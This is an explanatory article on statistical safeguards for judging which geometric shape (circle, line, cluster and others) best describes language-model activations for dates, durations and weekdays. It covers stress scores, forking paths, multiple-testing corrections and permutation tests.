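# Statistical Safeguards for Choosing Among Geometric Hypotheses About Model Activations

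## Why the best-fitting shape can mislead

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token position. The vector for one layer, one token position and one input is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector that came in. The running sum is known as the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers, and each of its activations holds 3,072 numbers. The activation for "January" at layer 10 is therefore one point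 in a space with 3,072 dimensions.

One such point is of little use. Suppose a researcher writes a few hundred sentences that differ mainly in the date they mention, runs them through the model, and collects the activation at the same layer and token position each time. Each activation is a point labeled with its day of the year. If some two-dimensional projection of these points shows the days in order around a ring, with 31 December beside 1 January, then the activations for dates form a circle, at least in that projection.

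Researchers have reported several such shapes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the days of the week in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues found durations along a logarithmically compressed line, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years (*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, 2025). When they asked models which of three people had done something in a given season, the dates formed one cluster per season.

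Getting the shape right matters in practice. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week towards another by overwriting its activation mid-computation. The model's answer moved through the days in order when they followed a curve fitted through all seven, but probability jumped between non-adjacent days when they followed a straight line.

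But a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve to the weekdays and concluded that the model behaves more as if it had seven separate states arranged in a ring. If the arc between Wednesday and Thursday represented the passing hours, pushing the activation halfway along it should change the time of day the model predicts. The prediction moved by less than 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds. The weekdays do lie on a circle, but it took an intervention, not just a good fit, to test whether the arcs between them mean anything. Statistical safeguards address the narrower worry that a shape may rank first because of luck or how the analyst searched.

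### Seven candidates for the calendar

Tiblias and colleagues specified seven candidate shapes and compared how well they fit a model's activations on prompts about dates. Each prompt describes three people who did the same thing on different dates, such as taking a bus on the 16th of January, and ends with a cue like "The first person that took a bus was". The label is the date that belongs to the right answer. They compared the shapes across layers and at three token positions: the end of the date, the end of the prompt, and the model's answer. They scored each shape by its stress, the mismatch between the distances the shape implies and the distances among the projected activations. The table gives minus log stress, so higher is better, averaged over 500 random redrawings of the data for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

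| Candidate shape | Arrangement of the dates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Around a ring, with distances measured straight across it | 2.268 |
| Discrete circle | Around a ring, with distances counted in steps along it | 2.211 |
| Semicircle | Along half a ring, with the two ends of the year far apart | 2.146 |
| Log semicircle | Along half a ring, with later dates squeezed together | 1.956 |
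| Line | Evenly along a straight line | 1.854 |
| Log line | Along a straight line, with later dates squeezed together | 1.225 |
| Cluster | Every date equally far from every other | 0.462 |

The circle scores best, as most people would have guessed, but the gaps are small. It leads the discrete circle by only 0.057 and the semicircle by only 0.122, even though the semicircle puts New Year's Eve as far as possible from New Year's Day. In the base version of the same model, which was not trained to follow instructions, the top shape depended on the scoring method. The discrete circle came first when Tiblias and colleagues used cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on nine tenths of the data and scoring on the rest), while the circle came first under the 500 redrawings. They acknowledge that the scores are often close, which makes it hard to pick a single best shape.

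### What a p-value means here

The null hypothesis is that a pattern arose by chance, for instance that the activations carry no information about the date. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the circle's p-value is 0.03, a fit at least this good would turn up about three times in a hundred if the activations carried no information about the date. People often misread this as a 3% probability that the null hypothesis is true.

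By convention, many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, and with this threshold it happens in about one such test in twenty. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Small effects, small samples, noisy measurements and high variation all reduce it.

Low power hides real effects and also makes a larger share of the significant results false. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed shapes are real. At the 0.05 threshold, the 90 spurious shapes yield about 4.5 false positives. A test with 80% power also detects 8 of the real shapes, so roughly two thirds of the significant results are correct. With 20% power it detects only 2, and most of the significant results are false.

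It also matters which null hypothesis a test rejects. Rejecting "no information about the date" supports the circle, but it supports the semicircle just as much and probably the line too, since any shape that keeps the dates roughly in order should beat chance. A test needs far more power to distinguish a circle from a discrete circle, where the difference is 0.057, than to show that dates have some geometry, where the effect is large.

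### Overfitting, selection and forking paths

Three different problems can put an undeserving shape at the top, and they call for different remedies.

Overfitting happens when a flexible fit matches the noise in the data. Tiblias and colleagues fit a linear projection from the full activation space down to three dimensions, using at most 500 activations per model and task. With 3,072 coordinates and 500 points, the fit is so flexible that some projection will send the points to any 500 places in three-dimensional space, unless the activations happen to be linearly dependent. An analyst could shuffle the dates at random and still produce a perfect circle. The method's small penalty on large weights reduces this problem but does not remove it. A score on the data used for the fit is therefore close to worthless, and Tiblias and colleagues rightly compute stress on data held out from the fit.

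Choosing the highest-scoring shape can mislead even when the scores come from held-out data. If each score is right on average but carries some random error, the highest score will tend to belong to a shape whose error happened to be favourable, so the winner's score is too high on average. The standard errors for the circle and its nearest rival are about 0.004 to 0.005 over 500 redrawings, which implies that a single redrawing scatters by roughly 0.1. If all seven shapes fitted equally well, and each score came from one redrawing with an independent normal error of that size, the best of the seven scores would be too high by about 0.135 on average, which is more than the circle's lead over the semicircle. In practice the bias is smaller but still upward, because the shapes share their data, so their errors partly cancel when an analyst compares them, and averaging over redrawings removes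 some of the noise.

The garden of forking paths is harder to see because it can arise even when the analyst runs only one test. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish "fishing", where a researcher performs many tests and reports the best, from a single test whose details depend on the data. They write the single test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about what to exclude, how to code the data and what to compare. With different data, the researcher would have made different choices. They complained that when critics describe this situation, researchers hear an accusation of fishing, which they can truthfully deny.

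One of their cases is a study that reported that women wear red or pink more often at peak fertility. The researchers combined the two colours, but a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fit their theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the cycle and compared those days with all others. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each choice had a reasonable justification, but neither team had registered its choices in advance.

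The same thing can easily happen with shapes. Suppose an analyst plans to test whether dates form a circle, but plots the activations first, notices a gap between December and January, and tests a semicircle instead. Having run only one test, the analyst sees no reason to correct for two. But if looking at the plot reliably leads the analyst to whichever of two independent tests would give the better result, and each test uses a 5% significance level, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. This is the same as if the analyst had run both tests and kept the better result.

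Michael Wiebe, then a PhD student in economics, asked more or less whether forking paths are just multiple testing under another name, in the letter that opens *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog. The two problems are closely related, but they have an important practical difference. An analyst who fits seven shapes can count them and adjust for the count, but nobody can count the tests that the analyst would have run on different data.

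Gelman and Loken argue that anyone using p-values has to consider what researchers would have done with different data, because a p-value is itself a statement about data that might have occurred. They also concede that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. This matters for interpretability, where activations are easy to collect and some structures are strong. Multiplicity is therefore much less of a threat to the claim that dates have some geometry than to the claim that the circle fits better than its closest rivals.

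### Counting the forks

In the calendar example, the easily counted part of the search covers seven shapes, 28 layers and three token positions, which makes 7 × 28 × 3 = 588 fits. Suppose the activations contained no date information and an analyst tested each fit separately at the 0.05 level. The expected number of false positives would be 588 × 0.05, or about 29. If the tests were independent, the chance of no false positives would be less than one in a trillion.

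These numbers are an illustration. Tiblias and colleagues ranked the shapes and tested the differences between them, rather than testing 588 fits in this way. Such fits are also not independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and a circle resembles a discrete circle. This doesn't change the expected count of 29 false positives, but they would come in clumps, with few or none in some datasets and long runs of adjacent layers in others. A long run looks very persuasive if the layers are mistaken for separate pieces of evidence. The whole study covers more than sixty thousand fitted shapes across several models and tasks.

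The count also leaves out every choice that came before the fits:

- **Prompts.** Tiblias and colleagues keep only prompts that the model answered correctly. This is sensible if the aim is to study successful reasoning, but it changes which points are in the cloud.
- **Labels.** The durations in their dataset are themselves spaced roughly logarithmically, and they caution that the compressed line may be an artefact of this.
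- **Centring.** Gupta and colleagues found that weekday activations from ordinary web text spread widely around each day's average, with a typical scatter of 0.65 of the ring's radius. After they subtracted the shift that each sentence gives to all seven days alike, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the smear became seven distinct clusters.
- **Dimensions.** Three-dimensional space has room for only four points at equal distances from one another. That suits four seasons, but with up to 365 different dates the cluster shape could never have done well.
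- **Metric.** Straight-line distances and distances along a fitted curve can rank the same candidates differently, as can different ways of turning distances into a score.

If four such choices each had two defensible options, the number of fits would grow 16-fold, from 588 to 9,408, with about 470 expected false positives.

The best measurement of how much such choices matter in interpretability work concerns circuits, the parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, specified a grid of 18,480 defensible analyses of GPT-2 small in advance. One of the seven procedures for finding circuits failed to run, which left 15,840 analyses. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit and hence a claim about how the model does the task. Two of these, chosen at random, disagreed on the claim 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was that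 the early layers were responsible, and the second most common was that the late layers were. Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. The study covers one small model and one task and does not involve shapes, so the percentages do not carry over to the calendar example. But they are a reason to doubt that reasonable analysts will reach the same conclusion on their own.

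Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, found a similar problem in behavioural experiments. Across 2,430 ways of testing whether an initial number biases a language model's later estimates, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. She points out that another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and that published papers usually show no sign of discarded runs. Fitting another shape to stored activations takes even less time and money.

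Interpretability has few shared rules for dealing with this problem. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field lacks widely enforced standards for auditing experiments, and they list cherry-picked examples and missing sanity checks among its common pitfalls. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, includes methods for testing many hypotheses at once among the contributions statisticians could still make.

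Most of the tools already exist, and analysts can apply them in a fixed order. First, they write down the candidate shapes and the score before looking at any results. They check that the activations have structure to explain, because one candidate will rank first even if all of them fit badly. They choose a shape on one part of the data and test it on another, then rank the candidates and test whether the differences in score exceed the noise. They correct for every shape, layer and concept they tried. If they thought of a shape only after seeing the data, they use selective inference, a group of methods that account for that choice. Finally, they confirm the winner on new prompts and by intervening on the model, as Gupta and colleagues did with the weekdays.

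## Listing the candidate shapes and fixing the score

The hypothesis "dates lie on a circle" is too vague to score until an analyst decides how to space the dates around the circle and how to count a point that falls off it. Tiblias and colleagues settle both questions by writing each shape as a distance function, a formula that takes the labels of two inputs and gives the distance that should separate their activations after projection. They then search for a projection in which the activations lie that far apart, a method they call supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS).

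### From a distance function to a stress score

In the calendar example the labels run from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. If δ is the gap between two labels, the distance function for the circle is

d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ))

This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. Dates three months apart have a δ of about 0.25 and should lie 1.41 apart. Dates six months apart should lie 2 apart, the full width of the circle, and 31 December should coincide with 1 January. For the line, d is simply δ, so the two ends of the year are as far apart as possible. For the semicircle, d is 2 sin(πδ/2), and for the cluster, d is 0 if two inputs have the same date and 1 otherwise.

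The rest of the procedure is the same for every shape:

1. Compute the ideal distance for each pair of training inputs, square it, and enter it in a table D.
2. Turn the table into coordinates by classical scaling, which works like redrawing a map from a chart of distances between cities. The analyst computes B = −½HDH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is a matrix that subtracts averages. The m eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give every input m ideal coordinates. Tiblias and colleagues use m = 3.
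3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to the ideal coordinates by ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. The solution is W = YᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹, where X holds the activations and Y the ideal coordinates, both with their means subtracted. The penalty α is 0.1.
4. Apply W to held-out activations and compute the stress, S = Σ(p − d)² / Σd², where p is the distance between two projected points, d is their ideal distance, and the sums run over all pairs.

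Step 3 is the first to use the activations. The earlier steps depend only on the labels and the chosen shape, so an analyst can fix them before looking at the model. Searching directly for the projection that best matches the distances takes a lot of computation, so step 3 uses a regression to match coordinates instead. W is therefore not exactly the projection with the lowest stress.

A stress of 0 means that every distance is right, and a projection that sends all the points to one spot has a stress of 1. If the logarithm is natural, the circle's score of 2.268 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct corresponds to a stress of about 0.10. The square root of that is 0.32, so the typical error is about a third of the typical distance. The circle, the best of the seven shapes, is therefore a fairly rough description of where the dates lie. When the same model has to pick out a season, the cluster's score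 of 6.846 corresponds to a typical error of about 3%.

### Correlating distances with a template

Neuroscientists have a simpler way to score a shape that doesn't need the projection. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher tabulates the distances between the measured patterns and the distances that a hypothesis implies (the template), then correlates the two tables. *Establishing the cognitive signature of human brain networks* applies this method to brain scans and uses Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances. According to the review *Representational geometry*, the method's main attraction is that two tables of distances can be compared directly, so nobody has to work out which brain location corresponds to which unit of a computer model.

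*Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* uses templates similar to the calendar shapes. For contrast, an image at level 0.9 is one step from level 0.7, two from 0.5 and three from 0.3, so the levels form a line. For orientation, a pattern tilted at 22.5 degrees is equally far from one at 67.5 and one at 157.5, so the orientations form a circle. The templates for different features were almost uncorrelated (r ≈ −0.01), so a match with one was not a by-product of a match with another.

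The calendar shapes would fail that check badly, because they are rival templates for the same label. If the dates are spread evenly over the year, the formulas above imply a correlation of 0.63 between the distances for the line and the circle, 0.74 between the circle and the semicircle, and 0.99 between the line and the semicircle. Spearman's correlation can't distinguish the line from the semicircle, or the circle from the discrete circle, because the shapes in each pair put the distances between dates in the same order. Yet the stress scores of the line and the semicircle differ by 0.29, more than twice the circle's lead over the semicircle. So whether two candidates count as different hypotheses can depend on the score.

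Template correlation involves no fitting, so it cannot overfit in the way a projection from 3,072 dimensions can. It also has a natural zero, because the expected correlation is zero for every template if the activations are unrelated to the dates. But it uses the whole activation, including whatever the model represents about the names and actions in the prompt. This other information could easily hide a small ring of dates, even a perfect one. SMDS can find such a ring, but it requires a flexible fit and its scores have no common zero.

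### Whether different shapes' scores are comparable

Suppose the activations carried no information about the dates, and every pair of held-out points ended up the same distance apart. Tiblias and colleagues do not work out what the stress would be, but it follows from their formula. The best common distance is the mean of the ideal distances, and with that choice

S = 1 − (mean d)² / (mean d²)

For a line with evenly spread labels, the mean distance is 1/3 and the mean squared distance is 1/6, so the stress is 1 − (1/9)/(1/6), or about 0.33. For a circle, the two means are 4/π and 2, so the stress is 1 − 8/π², or about 0.19. The circle fits much better even though there is no structure to fit, because its distances vary less relative to their mean and a constant therefore approximates them better.

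In three dimensions, at most four points can all be equally far apart. Hundreds of points come closest to this when they are spread evenly over a sphere, where the squared mean distance is 8/9 of the mean squared distance. So if their positions are unrelated to the dates, the lowest possible stress is 1 − (8/9) × (mean d)² / (mean d²). The table shows the results of this calculation for four of the seven shapes, alongside the scores that Tiblias and colleagues found for dates.

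| Shape | Stress, all distances equal | Stress, random points on a sphere | The same as a score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 2.268 |
| Discrete circle | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 2.211 |
| Semicircle | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 2.146 |
| Line | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.854 |

The published scores are far higher than those for random points, so the activations almost certainly carry information about the date. But the four shapes rank in the same order on random points as on the real activations. The circle scores 0.41 higher than the line in the published results and 0.38 higher on random points.

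Subtracting one column from the other isn't a sound correction, although it would move the semicircle into first place and the circle into third. The head start shrinks as the fit improves, and activations lying exactly on a line would give the line a stress of zero, beating the circle despite its head start. The sphere is also a best case, since a regression on uninformative activations will usually do worse. The proper baseline is the score each shape gets when the analyst shuffles the labels. The few published baselines differ, ranging from 0.81 to 1.00 for the circle on dates and from 0.24 to 0.52 for the log line on durations and frequencies.

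The labels in the calendar task are probably not evenly spread either, because the right answer is the earliest of three dates, which favours the early months. If the three dates are independent draws, the stress with all distances equal becomes 0.39 for the line and 0.27 for the circle. The gap is smaller, but the circle still has the lower stress.

Until an analyst has those baselines, a modest lead for the circle over the line is weak evidence. A win deserves more trust when the winning shape has the lower baseline. On durations in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the log line scored 2.943 and the circle 1.865. A higher baseline for the circle could not explain the log line's lead.

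Some shapes also have a maximum score because no set of points can match their distances exactly. The discrete circle counts distance in steps, so for four seasons it puts neighbours 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart. No four points can satisfy this. If spring is 1 from both winter and summer, and those two are 2 apart, spring must lie exactly halfway between them. So must autumn, but then spring and autumn coincide when they should be 2 apart. Classical scaling produces a square with sides of 1.41 and diagonals of 2, which has a stress of 0.057 and a score of 2.86. In all seven models that Tiblias and colleagues compared on the season task, the discrete circle scored between 2.83 and 3.05, while the ordinary circle scored between 5.98 and 7.79. The discrete circle's low scores come almost entirely from its impossible distances and provide very little evidence about the models.

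The problem is milder with a full year of dates, but it still matters for the closest comparison in the calendar example. For evenly spread dates, the first two ideal coordinates of the discrete circle trace the same ring as those of the circle, and the third adds a ripple. Even a perfect ring would leave the discrete circle with a stress of at least 0.014, while the published stress scores of the two shapes differ by only about 0.006. Much of the comparison is therefore about how to measure distance around a ring, not whether the model has one.

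The size of a projection can also affect its score. Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, studied ordinary stress, which compares distances before and after a projection. They enlarged each projection tenfold, which leaves the arrangement of the points unchanged. A random scatter then had lower stress than multidimensional scaling, a method that minimises stress directly, in nearly 80% of trials. Measures that don't depend on overall size gave the same rankings before and after the enlargement.

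SMDS is less exposed to this, because the regression sets the size of the projection. But regression on noisy data shrinks its predictions towards the average. A projection that reproduced the circle perfectly but at 80% of its proper size would have a stress of 0.04 and a score of at most 3.2. Smelser and colleagues propose scale-normalised stress, which multiplies all the projected distances by the factor that minimises stress, Σdp/Σp². (The formula printed in their paper has Σd² in the denominator, which does not give the minimum.) This removes the penalty for shrinkage but not the circle's advantage, because the calculation above already assumes the best possible size.

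### When the data cannot separate the candidates

In one task, Tiblias and colleagues asked which of three people had done something in a cold or a warm month. The label has only two values, and six of the seven shapes scored 6.306 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The seventh, the circle, scored 0.000.

Both results follow from the distance functions. With two labels, the only distance is between cold and warm. Rescaling it doesn't change the stress, because the ideal coordinates, the fitted map and the denominator of the stress all change in proportion. A line, a semicircle and a pair of clusters are therefore the same hypothesis. The circle fails because its formula puts labels 0 and 1 at the same point. That is harmless when it merges 31 December with 1 January, but here it merges cold with warm, so every ideal distance is zero and the stress is zero divided by zero.

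Tiblias and colleagues call these scores unreliable and recommend simpler methods for two-valued labels. Their charts still rank the shapes, with the discrete circle first in the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B and the log line first in that of Llama-3.2-3B. A ranking puts one candidate first even when the candidates are identical. The same problem can arise with three labels, because three evenly spaced points on a circle form an equilateral triangle, which is also the arrangement the cluster shape requires.

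The cluster shape has a different problem. It needs far more dimensions than the three that SMDS keeps. With 365 equally common dates, the ideal arrangement spreads evenly over 364 dimensions, so those three account for less than 1% of its total squared distance.

When Tiblias and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 10, the cluster's score rose while the other shapes' scores stayed nearly constant. (Their text says the cluster's stress increases, but their chart plots minus log stress, so the rising score means that stress falls, which is consistent with the geometry.) They recommend using the same number of dimensions for all shapes, which is sensible for consistency but doesn't make the comparison fair to the cluster. An analyst who considers clusters a serious alternative should group the dates into a few categories, such as the four seasons, or allow enough dimensions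 for all the dates.

### Scores that carry units

A score can also produce a clear but wrong ranking because it measures size as well as shape. The clearest example comes from *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026), which examines whether classes such as cats and dogs become less entangled as an image classifier trains.

For each pair of classes, Majhi took the activations of a sample of images and placed a ball of radius r around each point. The region where the two classes' balls overlap has an Euler characteristic, roughly the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. Majhi computed this for 200 values of r and took the area under the curve of its absolute value against r. Classes that overlap less than chance tend to have a smaller area. But r is a length, so doubling the length of every activation doubles the area without changing how much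 the classes overlap.

Majhi compared each checkpoint with the next in five training runs of a small network, at five stages of the network and for 45 pairs of classes. Each run had 11 steps from one checkpoint to the next, which gave 12,375 tests in total. On the raw area, 5,633 of them were significant. All 1,125 tests from the first epoch (one pass through the training data) were significant and indicated more entanglement, even though the classes were on average moving apart. The activations were spreading out so fast that the area expected by chance grew twentyfold in the deepest stage.

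Dividing the area by the largest radius removes the units. With this correction, 2,707 tests were significant, and 2,026 of them indicated less entanglement. In the first epoch, 687 were significant, and 485 of those indicated less entanglement. With the raw area, all 225 tests of the earliest stage between epochs 50 and 60 had also shown a significant change, but over those epochs the overlap relative to chance was flat and the activations were only shrinking.

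A much simpler statistic, the share of each point's nearest neighbours that belong to the other class, supports the corrected version. On the same images, 2,933 of its 3,456 significant steps pointed to less entanglement. A stricter correction for multiple testing left only 254 of the 2,707 results significant, all from the first epoch, so the evidence for later changes is weaker. Across 96 networks, features based on the raw area predicted test accuracy far better than a version measured relative to chance (R² of 0.94 against 0.34), but the raw area was the wrong quantity for the question about overlap. The episode is worrying because the tests were valid. Majhi found that they gave false positives at about the advertised rate, and they correctly detected a change in something other than entanglement.

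This exact failure cannot happen in SMDS, because Majhi measured the overlap of classes rather than the shape of a concept, and stress is a ratio without units. But a related failure can happen because the ridge penalty is fixed at 0.1. Doubling the length of every activation has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a quarter, so if activations are longer in later layers, those layers are regularised less and the comparison across layers is uneven. Rescaling the activations to a common size in each layer before the fit avoids this.

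### The best of the list

Even with a fair score, the winner is only the best of the shapes that someone thought to include. Tiblias and colleagues state that their method tests candidate shapes and does not discover new ones. Earlier researchers had projected a model's representation of places onto a flat map, which would have won if it had been the only candidate. In their experiment on cities, Tiblias and colleagues added a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface, and the sphere fitted best in all three models they compared.

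For dates, the true shape could be a bent ring, or twelve monthly clumps arranged in a ring. Neither is among the seven candidates, and in both cases the circle would probably fit better than the other six. The circle's typical error is about a third, which is large enough that shapes like these could fit better. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that researchers should propose new hypotheses when no shape clearly wins, and that a model may use several geometries at once.

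Many concepts have no obvious list of candidate shapes. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) point out that concepts with many values, such as animals or countries, have many more possible geometries than yes-or-no concepts, and that researchers cannot assume a circle in advance. They compared ten methods covering five kinds of geometry, on six concepts and four models. To avoid favouring any one geometry, they drew random points from each fitted region, pushed the model's activations towards those points, and checked whether the output mentioned the concept and covered its whole range.

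Flat regions that need not pass through the origin steered the models more reliably than single directions or flat regions that must pass through it. Curves did about as well as the best methods, but only for concepts with a natural order, such as days and years. A flat region with no internal arrangement is therefore a serious alternative to any elaborate shape. SMDS cannot score it because it has no distance function, so an analyst who wants to include it needs a second kind of score, such as the one Appapogu and colleagues use.

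The list should include the dull explanations a sceptic would offer first. For dates, these are a line, which would mean that the model tracks only earlier and later, and a few clusters for seasons. Each explanation needs enough dimensions and suitable labels for a fair comparison, because a bad setup, such as 365 clusters in three dimensions, can easily make it score poorly.

The list should also be free of near-duplicates. An analyst can find them without using the activations by computing the distances each candidate predicts between the actual labels and correlating these across candidates. The analyst can also generate artificial points on one shape, add realistic noise, and see whether the procedure picks that shape again. If two candidates can't be distinguished in practice, the analyst can drop one or decide in advance to report them as a single family. For the calendar, "a ring"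 is a better-supported claim than "a circle rather than a discrete circle". In later steps, duplicates add comparisons to correct for and can split first place between two versions of the same idea.

The analyst needs to fix the remaining choices at the same time: the score, the number of dimensions, the ridge penalty, the scaling of the activations, the rule for excluding prompts, and the layers and token positions. This has become more pressing as the tools have improved. The contributor credits for UKP Lab's *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, a free software package from the group behind SMDS, list sixteen shapes, including a spiral, a torus and a Klein bottle, and four scores. The package's discovery function tries a list of shapes and ranks them from best to worst. The example in its instructions uses two dimensions, where the published study used three, and that difference alone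 would change the cluster's score. Sixteen shapes and four scores make 64 combinations before the analyst has chosen a layer, although not every shape suits every kind of label. The analyst can record the list and the settings in a dated file before the first run, which takes a few minutes. Any shape added later belongs in a separate category, because the data may have suggested it.

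## Checking that there is structure to explain

Tiblias and colleagues found that, on prompts about times of day, the circle scored best of the seven shapes in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and that its lead was statistically significant. Yet they also report that their method found no well-organised shape at the end of those prompts. So before comparing the candidates, an analyst needs to know how well they would score if there were no structure to find. A null model, which is a version of the data or the network with the claimed structure removed, provides those scores.

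### The permutation test

The simplest null model keeps the activations and shuffles the labels. For the circle on calendar dates, the test has five steps:

1. Run the full analysis with the real dates and record the circle's score on held-out data.
2. Shuffle the dates among the prompts, so that an activation from a prompt about March may carry a label from October.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on the shuffled dates, including the fit of the projection and any choice of layer or settings, and record the score.
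4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled runs, and count the number b that score at least as well as the real one.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

If the activations had nothing to do with the dates, the real labels would be like one more shuffle, and their score would be equally likely to have any rank among the 1 + B scores. The 1s in the formula count the real labels as one of the arrangements. Without them, an analyst who ran 99 shuffles and saw none match the real score would report a p-value of zero instead of 1 in 100.

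The test is valid for any number of shuffles B, but B limits how small the p-value can get. With 999 shuffles, the minimum is 0.001. The simplest correction for the 588 fits in the calendar example requires p-values of at most 0.05/588, which takes at least 11,759 shuffles.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If an analyst picks the best of 28 layers for the real dates but scores every shuffle at that same layer, only the real run benefits from the search. The shuffle also has to match how the analyst built the data. If each sentence appears seven times, once for each weekday, the analyst should shuffle the days within each sentence.

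### Shuffled dates, durations and clock times

Tiblias and colleagues ran shuffled-label controls for the best shape in each task, using five-fold cross-validation. The table shows some of their results, with the scores for the real labels calculated from the differences they published.

| Task and shape | Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, circle | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.927 | 0.995 |
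| Dates, circle | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.930 | 0.855 |
| Dates, circle | gemma-2-2b-it | 2.369 | 0.806 |
| Durations, log line | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.003 | 0.513 |
| Clock times, circle | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.210 | 0.987 |
| Clock times, circle | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.044 | 0.978 |

For dates in Llama, shuffling raises the stress from about 0.15 to 0.37, so held-out scoring detects the meaningless fits that such a flexible projection allows.

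The clock times look much worse. In Qwen, the real labels reduce the stress by only about 6%. Tiblias and colleagues give only one shuffled-label control score for each task and model, so we can't tell whether that reduction exceeds the usual variation between shuffles. They also ran the control only for the winning shape, so the other six have no baseline of their own.

They do report p-values for a related experiment. Their duration prompts contain both a length of time and a starting date, so they fitted a flat two-dimensional arrangement with one direction for each. The fit scored 2.173, 2.585 and 2.595 in the three models with the real labels, and 0.469, 0.506 and 0.519 with shuffled labels. The p-value was 0.031 in each model.

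Three identical p-values suggest that each is the smallest the test can give. Tiblias and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Under the null hypothesis, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Five pairs therefore have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs, only one of which is all positive, so a one-sided test can't give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.031. The published table doesn't state the number of pairs or whether the test was one-sided. Five pairs would match the five folds in their other shuffled controls, but a two-sided test on six pairs has the same minimum.

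In either case, 0.031 means only that the real labels did better in every comparison. The p-value would have been the same if they had done better by just 0.01 each time. The size of the gap is far better evidence. In Llama it is 1.7, with standard errors of 0.114 and 0.020. The folds also aren't independent, since any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their data. A permutation test with 999 shuffles would avoid both problems.

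### When there are few possible orderings

Having few categories also limits how small the p-value can be. Suppose an analyst averages the activations for each weekday and tests whether the seven averages lie in calendar order around a ring. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign the days to the averages, but rotating or reversing a ring doesn't change its order, so each arrangement is counted 2 × 7 = 14 times. That leaves 360 distinct orderings and a minimum p-value of 1/360, or about 0.003.

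There are (n − 1)!/2 distinct ways to order n items around a ring. Twelve months have almost 20 million orderings, but five items have only 12, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. Four seasons have only 3 orderings, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/3, so a test that shuffles their averages cannot show at the 0.05 level that they lie in order around a ring.

Shuffling the labels among individual prompts avoids this limit but tests a different hypothesis. It breaks up the clusters of prompts about the same day, so the real labels would fit much better than shuffled ones even if the seven clusters sat in random positions. Shuffling the labels among the seven cluster averages keeps the clusters intact and tests only their order.

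David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, used the second method to examine whether a prompt can rearrange a model's representation of the weekdays. They told models that the calendar had been redefined and listed the days in a scrambled order. They then averaged the activation at the prompt's last token over many queries to get one point per day, and computed the rank correlation between the distances among these points and the number of steps between the days around a ring.

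Over ten scrambled orders, Gemma-31B scored 0.87 on average for the imposed order and −0.03 for the usual one. Because David and Fomin drew the orders at random, this match cannot come from how often the days appear together in the training text. The effect depends on the model and the token position. Qwen-9B scored 0.10 for the imposed order and 0.44 for the usual one. In Gemma-31B, the activations at the name of the day still followed the usual order, and the imposed order appeared only towards the end of the sentence.

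They also compared one scrambled context with all 5,040 orderings, and the imposed order tied for the best fit. They report 15 orderings with the top score, but ties must come in sets of 14, so the correct number is almost certainly 14. That would mean only one ring, the imposed one, fitted best. Since all 5,040 orderings are rings, this is strong evidence about the order but not about the shape.

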